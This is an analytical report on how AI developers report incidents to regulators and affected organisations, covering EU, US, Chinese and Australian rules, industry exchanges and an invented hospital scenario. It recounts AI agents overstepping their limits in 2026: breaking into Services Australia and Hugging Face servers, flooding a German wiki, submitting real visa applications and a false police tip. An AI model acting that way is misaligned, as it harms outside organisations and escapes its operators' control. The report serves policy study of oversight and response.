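The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can meet the duties by signing a Code of Practice, or show in some other way that they comply.

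*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the Code with Chinese and American rules. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other harms have longer deadlines, up to 15 days. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which offers some reassurance but does not stop anyone from suing.

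The first report can be incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. Their reports to the AI Office must identify the affected parties, but the institute's summary does not include a duty to contact those parties.

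The Code's categories also leave gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident, in which agents filled a German wiki with their own messages, doesn't fit cleanly under either "security breach" or "serious harm". Although OpenAI had signed the Code, it could reasonably doubt whether the incident was reportable.

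California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Services Australia, the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications injured nobody, so a developer could argue that the law required no report about any of them.

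New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump also issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding these laws would generally take an act of Congress.

China's binding rules mostly concern the content AI systems produce. Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. In September 2025, a government standards committee issued non-binding emergency guidelines that are more relevant to the incidents of 2026. They cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases, from prevention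 to recovery.

The Chinese developer Z.ai has described something like a standing channel. It said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour communication protocol with contact points at government agencies. It also said it had held at least one full live drill in the past year. These are the company's own claims, and the contacts are with its own government.

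Older laws on data breaches don't fill the gap either. EU data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of the personal data it controls, counted from when it becomes aware of the breach. If an AI agent copies a hospital's records and the hospital doesn't notice, the 72 hours don't start until somebody tells it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

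### The White House statement and the guidance that followed

In October 2026, after Anthropic reported that its model had submitted visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News noted it was unclear how the government would monitor compliance or punish companies that failed to report. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that companies must also cooperate with the institutions their models have harmed.

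The Force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the missing process for companies to report incidents to the federal government (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Michael was still working on it with the companies in November.

By then the Force had also changed its approach to liability. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on Bloomberg's, describes a closed White House meeting at which officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because they feared that existing standards discouraged companies from sharing important information. A month earlier the same group had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that stayed silent. The account comes from one unnamed official. The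 liability limit was only a recommendation, so companies could not yet rely on it.

The most detailed American document on the subject is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents.

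The agencies define a *control incident* as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so an agent that breaks into a stranger's server causes both. A control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company, so the definition covers much more than SB 53 does.

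The definition leaves out actions that an attacker induces, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, but it matters little to the owner of the server whether an attacker induced the action. A developer that used the definition to decide whom to warn could wrongly leave the owner out.

The last three practices cover reporting. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with each organisation's responders, meet their legal duties to report, and voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to the agencies. Any duty to tell the public is separate and additional.

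An intermediate victim may need the transcript more than the final target does. If an agent used a small company's server to reach a bank, the bank has probably noticed something, but the small company may still have the agent's tools on that server.

### Australia's plan

On 10 November the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. He said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

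Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as advising the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese's statement goes further, but it will not be clear what would trigger a report until there is a bill.

Unlike the laws in California and New York, Australia's plan would include the affected organisation among those who receive reports. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, the government wants to set a deadline for AI companies to inform affected parties of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against the developer's intentions. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The government will also clarify how its own agencies should escalate such reports, which would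 address delays like the one at Services Australia, where OpenAI's warning remained for days.

### Exchanges, drafts and exercises

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection or incident response plans. The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but doesn't describe any of them. It is exploring ways to share with governments and hopes to admit more AI companies, but the agreement would still exclude organisations that aren't AI companies, such as the owner of a booking server.

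MITRE, the non-profit that combines airlines' safety data, launched a similar exchange for AI in 2024 with more than 15 companies. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* says that anyone can submit an incident online and that members receive the data with identifying details removed. This encourages people to contribute, but it also prevents the exchange from being used to tell a particular organisation that it has an intruder.

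SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would do both jobs. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting for the Open Secure AI Alliance, which published the proposal on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* lists the proposed deadlines:

- Tell the affected organisation immediately.
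- Tell exposed customers within 72 hours.
- Send the exchange a confidential report within four business days.
- Publish preliminary findings within 30 days.
- Report on repairs within 90 days.

The exchange would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell, a security director at Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable part. An agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies running similar agents could learn from the attempt. Krell also argues that the existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit misbehaving agents, because there is often nothing to patch.

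SAFE is still a proposal. The alliance that proposed it had more than 120 members in August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Those three are among the four developers that later disclosed most of the year's known incidents. If they stay out, the deadlines will mostly apply to companies that are more likely to receive a warning than to send one.

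The US government has also planned an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the Department of Homeland Security lead the centre, which would pass warnings about AI security to operators of critical infrastructure. A foreign port authority would presumably not be included.

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts from agencies and companies attended, and that one aim was to find opportunities to share information. A second exercise followed that September. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily send it information about AI-related cyber incidents.

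The first exercise dealt mainly with incidents that endanger an AI system, the systems it enables or the data they hold. Under the October 2026 definitions, the AI in these incidents was mostly the target, whereas in the Medicare case it was the source and the target involved no AI system. CISA had also invited the participants, so the exercise could not test whether a warning would reach someone CISA had not thought to invite.

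Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents and sets no deadlines for them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI announced one on 16 September 2026, eight days before Albanese made the Medicare breach public.

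Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case in which a model acted against its instructions or safety limits. Safety staff then assign the case to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

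Cases that may require telling a third party belong on the framework's slow track, which has no deadline. The fastest disclosure is for cases where probably nobody outside OpenAI needs to act. This is understandable in a policy about publishing, since a security hole in another organisation's server should be fixed before it is made public. But an affected organisation can't tell from the widely reported six and 12 days when it will be informed.

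Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his government and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied that the company contacts affected organisations as soon as it is confident that it has identified something. He gave no timeline, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

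Lehane's standard is weaker than the one his colleague Jason Kwon had given the Australian inquiry nine days earlier, that it was better to inform people even with partial information. A company can take a long time to become confident, so if OpenAI had applied Lehane's standard in August, it could have spent the same 29 days checking the Medicare case and still have kept its promise.

Anthropic signed an agreement with the Singapore government when it opened an office there on 14 October. The agreement covers technical exchanges on testing models and on incident response. The Straits Times mentions no duty to report and no deadline, but regular exchanges should at least help some people on each side get to know each other. Given the wildfire studies, these relationships look more useful than another telephone number, provided the exchanges are frequent enough.

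### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The case for mandatory reporting starts with the companies' record under voluntary arrangements. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI did not disclose its agents' activity on the German wiki because it didn't consider it a security incident and had described similar behaviour before. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting can always decide, perhaps sincerely, that an embarrassing event falls below it.

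OpenAI and Anthropic now say they want legal rules. A rule would protect a company that reports promptly from looking worse than a competitor that says nothing. But their support doesn't settle what the rule should contain, and companies that help write it may prefer a narrow one.

Opponents of a broad duty to report worry that companies would write poor reports. Hoefer observes that the more candid a report is about what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, the more it helps someone suing the company. Company lawyers would have good reason to make each report as short and vague as the law allowed. The Frontier Model Forum adds that broad definitions would bury serious reports under trivial ones.

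SAFE's voluntary scheme has the same weakness. Its draft says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so they could use a company's own report against it in court. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who has used NASA's confidential reporting system argues that people report voluntarily when the recipient cannot punish them and they get limited immunity in return, which would mean SAFE needs both.

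Giving immunity to developers who report AI incidents can leave victims without compensation. A pilot who reports drifting off course has usually harmed nobody, but if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's server, the hospital may spend a lot of money on repairs and want it back. Protecting the developer from a regulator's fine would not affect the hospital's claim, but protecting it from all liability would leave the hospital to cover the repairs itself.

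The dispute looks easier to resolve if the warning and the explanation are separate documents. Services Australia could have protected itself without knowing why OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agent. A law could require the short warning and leave the analysis of causes to a protected channel. Some companies would still hesitate, because the warning would admit that their agent was responsible, but it would contain much less that a lawyer could use against them.

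The US Congress may soon set some of these rules. Michael warned in November that without a clear framework Congress could write a law that would "kill the industry" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Such a report would help an affected organisation only if someone passed it on.

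### Early notice or complete notice

Lehane told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Both preferences are reasonable. OpenAI's review of old tests covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI systems flagged material for people to examine. If only one flag in 20 were a real intrusion (an invented figure), a company that passed on every flag would send 19 false alarms for each true one, and recipients would soon stop reading its reports.

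The Frontier Model Forum argues for timelines that leave room for thorough analysis, because companies will produce unreliable reports if they have to explain an incident before they know its cause. This is a good objection to requiring a full account within 72 hours, but not to requiring a short first notice. The EU Code already separates the two, with a quick report followed by updates.

The length of the deadline also matters less than one might expect. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August. If the deadlines had run from that day, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 15 August, the EU's five-day limit by 17 August and California's 15-day limit by 27 August. Even the last of these dates is two weeks before OpenAI's email of 10 September, although none of these laws would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia.

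The event that starts the time limit can make a bigger difference. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. If a 72-hour limit had run from confirmation, Google could have met it by reporting in September. If it had run from the first credible sign, the companies might have heard much sooner, but the warning would have been more likely to be wrong.

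Deadlines of this type do not shorten the time before a developer notices an incident. The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of more than two months over the false murder tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip. A rule could instead require developers to review their agents' logs within a set time. The key practices partly address this by recommending continuous monitoring.

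### Finding the person to tell

The texts mostly support the suspicion that these rules were designed for reporting to regulators. In the EU, California and New York, the law names the recipient, so the sender knows where to send its report. Under SAFE, the key practices and Australia's plan, a developer has the harder task of notifying an organisation it may never have dealt with, and none of the three includes a list of contact points.

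OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers a similar task, reporting flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. Under the policy, OpenAI prefers to email the maker's security address or file a private report on GitHub. These are sensible ways to reach a software company, but many other organisations have no security email address, and Services Australia was slow to check the one it had.

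The rules and agreements provide better for messages in the other direction, from affected third parties to developers. The key practices advise developers to set up channels for receiving this information, and the EU Code requires its signatories to have something similar. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar agent on its server should therefore have somewhere to write if it can guess which developer to contact, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

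The Mitiga executive advises potential victims to make themselves easy to find and to put notification terms in their contracts with every company that supplies them with AI agents. Being easy to find is useful for anyone, but the contract terms help only customers, and the same article says that recent incidents hit organisations that weren't running the agents at all. Mitiga sells security services to such organisations, so it has an interest in alarming them, but the complaint about the guidance is fair because its stated audience is developers and, to a lesser extent, companies that deploy agents.

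The article also gives a practical reason to settle this quickly: many organisations keep system logs for about 90 days. Staff at Services Australia first read OpenAI's email 84 days after the agent got in. Under a 90-day policy, they would have had six days left to save the evidence. The three companies that Gemini breached in May would have had no days left when Google confirmed the breaches.

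## Which lessons carry over to AI, and what has been proposed

An AI developer could build a standing channel from nine parts that other sectors already use. The evidence for some of these parts is much better than for others.

| Part | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A role staffed day and night | An answering service took Three Mile Island's call to its regulator, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited 35.5 hours | Strong, because the same failure recurs in unrelated sectors |
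| A second route | Letters and calls reached some website owners whom emails had missed | Moderate, from experiments that were mostly small |
| A way to prove identity | Some German website owners hunted for a number to check the sender, while digital signatures did not increase repairs | Good on doubt, thin on which check works best |
| Agreed severity terms | Strangers in similar jobs had the most trouble communicating at wildfires | Weak, because the study did not test shared terms |
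| Triggers for early, uncertain news | OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia while it looked for more facts | Fairly strong, but only from individual cases |
| Legal terms signed beforehand | An existing agreement brought help after Katrina, but sharing barely fell when US legal protections lapsed | Mixed |
| An acknowledgement deadline | Dutch organisations missed their own deadlines more than half the time | Weak for a deadline with no consequence |
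| A coordinator for strangers | CISA has warned thousands of organisations, but half the national teams in one experiment probably forwarded nothing | Mixed, and dependent on the coordinator |
| Regular drills | Leaders in Oklahoma City had trained together, but they also knew each other | Weak, because practice and acquaintance came together |

Weak evidence is a poor reason to leave out an unannounced test message, which takes only minutes. The staffed role is the expensive part, because covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. A small developer could instead put an engineer on call or share a duty desk with other companies.

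An acknowledgement deadline is most useful when the sender has a set next step if it passes. For example, if nobody answers the email within two hours, the developer telephones, and after four hours it calls the country's national response team. To prove its identity, the developer can include a case number in the warning and advise the recipient to look up the developer's main telephone number independently.

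AI developers don't yet have common terms for severity. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to score incidents and near misses by severity, but lists severity scores among the areas for future work. Until the agencies finish that work, two developers could rate the same intrusion differently. A recipient mostly needs to know whether to act immediately, so a first warning could use only two grades, "act now" and "investigate when you can".

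Legal protections for reporting incidents are also unfinished. On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Such protections might cover a hospital that reports a break-in, but the developer whose AI agent broke in would need separate terms.

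### What is different about AI

AI developers depend more on coordinators than dam operators do, because a dam operator can list the towns downstream, while an AI agent can turn up anywhere online, sometimes for a trivial reason. Hoefer writes that the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, and went looking for the real one when the practice copy failed to load. The Mitiga executive estimates in TechRadar that about half of the year's known incidents reached an outside party.

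The affected organisation may also not know whom to ask, as happened to Hugging Face in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses that case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source. An identifier in the agent's traffic might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI on the first day. But anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the identifier out, so a channel for AI incidents also has to let the affected organisation ask several developers at once.

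In most of the cases from other sectors, the organisation with the warning had not caused the danger. But a developer whose agent breaks into a server has to report its own fault, and the recipient has to rely on the responsible party's account. A TechRadar article advises organisations to treat an agent's record of its own actions as a claim and to keep their own logs where agents can't alter them. This is sound advice even when the developer is honest, because the developer sees only what its agent sent and received, not the effects on the recipient's systems.

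There may also be no patch for the underlying problem. The affected organisation can close the hole the agent used, but nobody can send it a fix that stops the model from trying another one. The developer can instead block particular users, switch off features or shut the model down (Tech Policy Press, 2024), but these measures hardly work once people have downloaded the model's weights. Under the key practices, a developer cancels the stolen credentials it controls, which leaves the affected hospital or bank to cancel the rest.

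Finally, competing companies hold many of the facts that others need. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a small number of developers hold most of the security-critical knowledge and have few settled ways of sharing it, and that a finding can become irrelevant within months as models change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some participants at a workshop of more than 400 people warned that agent failures may happen faster than human responders can act. To respond faster, a recipient could automatically cut off an account when a verified warning arrives, but a mistaken warning would then cause an outage before anyone had read it.

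### When to raise the alarm

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures.

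A year later, OpenAI's staff saw an alert about the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face, and advised that the test could continue. A written threshold might have led them to stop the test, but only if the alert had shown that the agents had crossed that threshold. This is a good reason to rehearse with real logs, in which the important entry is hard to spot.

Somani and colleagues also want protected channels for developers' employees to disclose risks. Such channels would have been relevant to the German wiki case, where employees said they had known for weeks. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reports on a new hotline that encourages AI agents to inform on each other. These tips might help with detection, but a person would have to check them before warning anyone.

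Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would have developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks, such as helping with a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model and order all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega models the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

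The trigger is the best part of this design because it doesn't require the developer to find out whether anyone suffered harm. If OpenAI had claimed that its safeguards would keep an agent out of other organisations' servers, the login at Services Australia would have weakened that claim. OpenAI would then have had to give notice by 13 August, a day after the latest date on which it could have recorded the access.

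The scheme has three gaps. It covers models only after their public release, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened in testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the cases earlier. A company that makes few precise claims would have few incidents to report. And the notice would go to an American agency, which would still have to find a contact in Canberra.

Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* summarises eight criteria that officials would apply in order. The first two remove events that AI did not help to cause, or that fall outside the scheme, such as military uses. Under the third, three kinds of event would go straight to international coordination, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The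 remaining criteria cover patterns of related events, severity on a five-level scale, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near misses. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), officials would then escalate the event, send an alert or discard it.

Under these criteria, the response to the Medicare intrusion depends heavily on how people read "loss of control". If the term covers an agent that leaves the limits of its test, the case goes straight to international coordination. If it doesn't, the damage is too slight for that, and the case leads only to an alert because it crosses the border between the two countries. Either decision would have brought in Australian officials.

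Gomez and Machado also compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They found that such rules can miss incidents because they require confirmed harm, apply to each event separately, or use legal tests that staff can't apply quickly. One test in the EU law is whether an event infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes for such tests in advance. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

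### Who does what once the alarm is raised

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers plan to prevent disasters but neglect how several organisations would respond together. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority, which would publish scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

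Comparing the plans could expose a deadlock before an emergency. For example, a developer might plan to wait for the government's instructions while the government plans to wait for the developer's analysis. The two control centres that lost MH370 had a similar misunderstanding, even though they knew each other well.

Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to prevent a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was needed. This is a reason to publish thresholds, though players in a game risk much less than a company that has to report its own agent. The registry would also help organisations that have had no prior contact only indirectly. A small hospital is unlikely to file a plan, but a developer's plan can state how the developer would contact such a hospital.

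A separate, early-stage proposal sets out who does what in the first 72 hours of an AI incident. The developer first secures the logs and keeps what it observed separate from what it thinks happened. An independent evaluator with access to the evidence then challenges the developer's explanation, and officials decide whether to suspend the model or warn others. Someone must tell the public what is happening by the third day.

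Separating diagnosis from decisions makes sense because the developer has both the best evidence and the strongest reason to prefer a mild explanation. The warning to the affected organisation can still go out in the first hours, listing the competing explanations and the developer's confidence in each.

Several people have proposed a larger coordinating body. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an American AI threat fusion centre, which would bring together analysts from different agencies. About 400 scientists called in October for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A registry is good for learning, but it would need a duty desk to be useful during an emergency. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*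 reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants the United States to have a crisis line with China and to share information about serious incidents with its allies.

Any such coordinator needs money. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a plausible host, has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI institute has almost $90 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Regular contact also has to start before a crisis, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues about Washington and Beijing. This fits the wildfire finding that a slight acquaintance did little good.

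### How experts ranked information sharing

*AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Its researchers interviewed five experts to draw up a list of about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 participants, half of them from industry, who added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing work on each project. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

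*C* = *I* / (*E* × (*n* + 1))

where *I* is average importance, *E* is average effort and *n* is the number of existing efforts. A project therefore scores lower if it is hard or if others are already working on it.

The two rankings don't belong to the same project. The researchers merged three that the experts had scored separately:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share threat intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
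| Organisations for sharing information, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 (7th) | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (7th, later 6th) |

Second place went to intelligence that governments would give to developers, and sixth place to writing recommendations. The protocols moved up from seventh because the researchers had already listed a higher-ranked project under importance. The ISAC, which most resembles a standing channel, did less well on both measures than the headline suggests. Its low cost-effectiveness doesn't mean experts thought it unimportant. Dividing each project's importance score by its cost-effectiveness score gives the combined penalty for effort and existing work, which was eight or nine times as large for the ISAC as for the protocols.

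The importance ranking is also sensitive to individual votes. The researchers converted scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. With 14 voters, one person choosing 4 instead of 5 would lower a project's average by 6.4 points. Two such changes would have moved intelligence sharing from second place to tenth. The survey is reasonable evidence that a small group of specialists takes sharing seriously, but it doesn't show whether sharing should rank second or tenth. It also didn't ask specifically about warning outsiders such as hospitals.

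### Objections

The first worry about early warnings is false alarms. Mengesha notes that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules. The tolerable number depends on their cost. Suppose a hospital spends $5,000 checking each warning, and a true warning saves it $200,000. Checking is worthwhile if more than one warning in 40 is true. That allows for many false alarms, but it assumes that staff take the thirtieth warning as seriously as the first. Developers can help by marking each warning as suspected or confirmed, and by withdrawing false ones promptly.

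Warnings can also **leak dangerous details**, as the PHP embargo did. A first warning can leave out how the agent got past its developer's controls, because the recipient doesn't need to know. The recipient does need to know which of its own machines is vulnerable, but that detail mostly endangers the recipient itself. A shared database of such vulnerabilities is a bigger risk. *AI Security Priorities* recommends access tiers for any exchange and advises the exchange's operators to protect it as a likely target.

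**Competition law** complicates exchanges between rival developers, who might use safety meetings to agree on release dates or prices. *AI Security Priorities* suggests clear limits on what members may discuss, along with legal protection for sharing in good faith. A warning from a developer to a hospital raises much less of a problem because the two don't compete, so competition law is a weak reason to delay it.

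**Large companies could capture the system** by writing rules that suit them. For example, requiring a desk staffed around the clock would cost a company with 50 employees proportionally far more than one with 5,000. Mengesha proposes an independent technical panel with rotating members, and a shared duty desk would reduce the cost for small firms. Neither measure fully solves the problem if a few large members pay most of the fees.

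The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will follow the plan. Mengesha proposes that companies post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a similar upfront payment, which developers get back gradually by taking part in good faith. Both schemes depend on someone noticing that a developer kept quiet, and the proof is usually in the developer's own logs. GovAI's recommendations would help because they include independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on which data developers must keep. Publishing how quickly each company answers unannounced test messages would be an easier first step.

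### A hospital on a Saturday

In an invented case, an agent being tested by a Californian developer gets into the laboratory server of a small hospital in Portugal on a Thursday. It leaves a program there that will start deleting old test results at 6 a.m. on Monday. A reviewer at the developer finds the login on Saturday at 6 p.m., Portuguese time.

Without any arrangements, engineers take four hours to confirm that the agent was theirs. Managers and lawyers discuss the matter until 7 p.m. on Monday, when someone emails the hospital's general address. A receptionist opens the message at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and forwards it to the hospital's IT contractor, who suspects fraud. The contractor doesn't finish checking the sender and finding a director to approve the shutdown until 4 p.m. on Wednesday, 58 hours after the deletions began.

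With the arrangements in place, one credible sign is enough for the developer to send a warning. Its duty officer sends one, marked "suspected", to Portugal's national response team at 7 p.m. on Saturday. The officer gives the name of the server and the time of the login, and asks that the hospital disconnect the server from the internet and keep its logs. The team acknowledges the message within the hour, rings the developer's published number to check the case number, and calls the hospital in Portuguese. The hospital has somebody on duty at night, even if the IT contractor is at home, and the server is off the internet by 11.30 p.m.

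The developer might also have only half of the arrangements, and send either an early warning to the general address or a late one through the national team. The table assumes that someone opens a weekend email at 9 a.m. on Monday and the hospital then takes as long to act on it as before.

| | Email to the general address | National response team |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent Saturday, 7 p.m.** | Server disconnected Tuesday, 4 p.m. | Server disconnected Saturday, 11.30 p.m. |
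| **Sent Monday, 7 p.m.** | Server disconnected Wednesday, 4 p.m. | Server disconnected Monday, 11.30 p.m. |

Only an early warning through the national team arrives before the Monday deadline. The full arrangements save 88.5 hours. The developer's decision to send sooner saves 48 of those hours, and a faster route to someone who can act saves the other 40.5.

This version assumes that the national team answers at the weekend. If there were an 80% chance of that, and the duty officer could reach the hospital directly half the time when the team didn't answer, a second route would raise the chance of getting through from 80% to 90%. The warning could also turn out to be false, if the engineers found by 10 p.m. that they had misread the log and the agent had never reached the hospital. The hospital's laboratory would then have spent part of a night without an outside connection. Because of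 this risk, the message asks staff to disconnect the server from the internet but leave it running, so that doctors inside the building can still look up results.

None of this would have saved the records if the reviewer had first opened the log on Tuesday.
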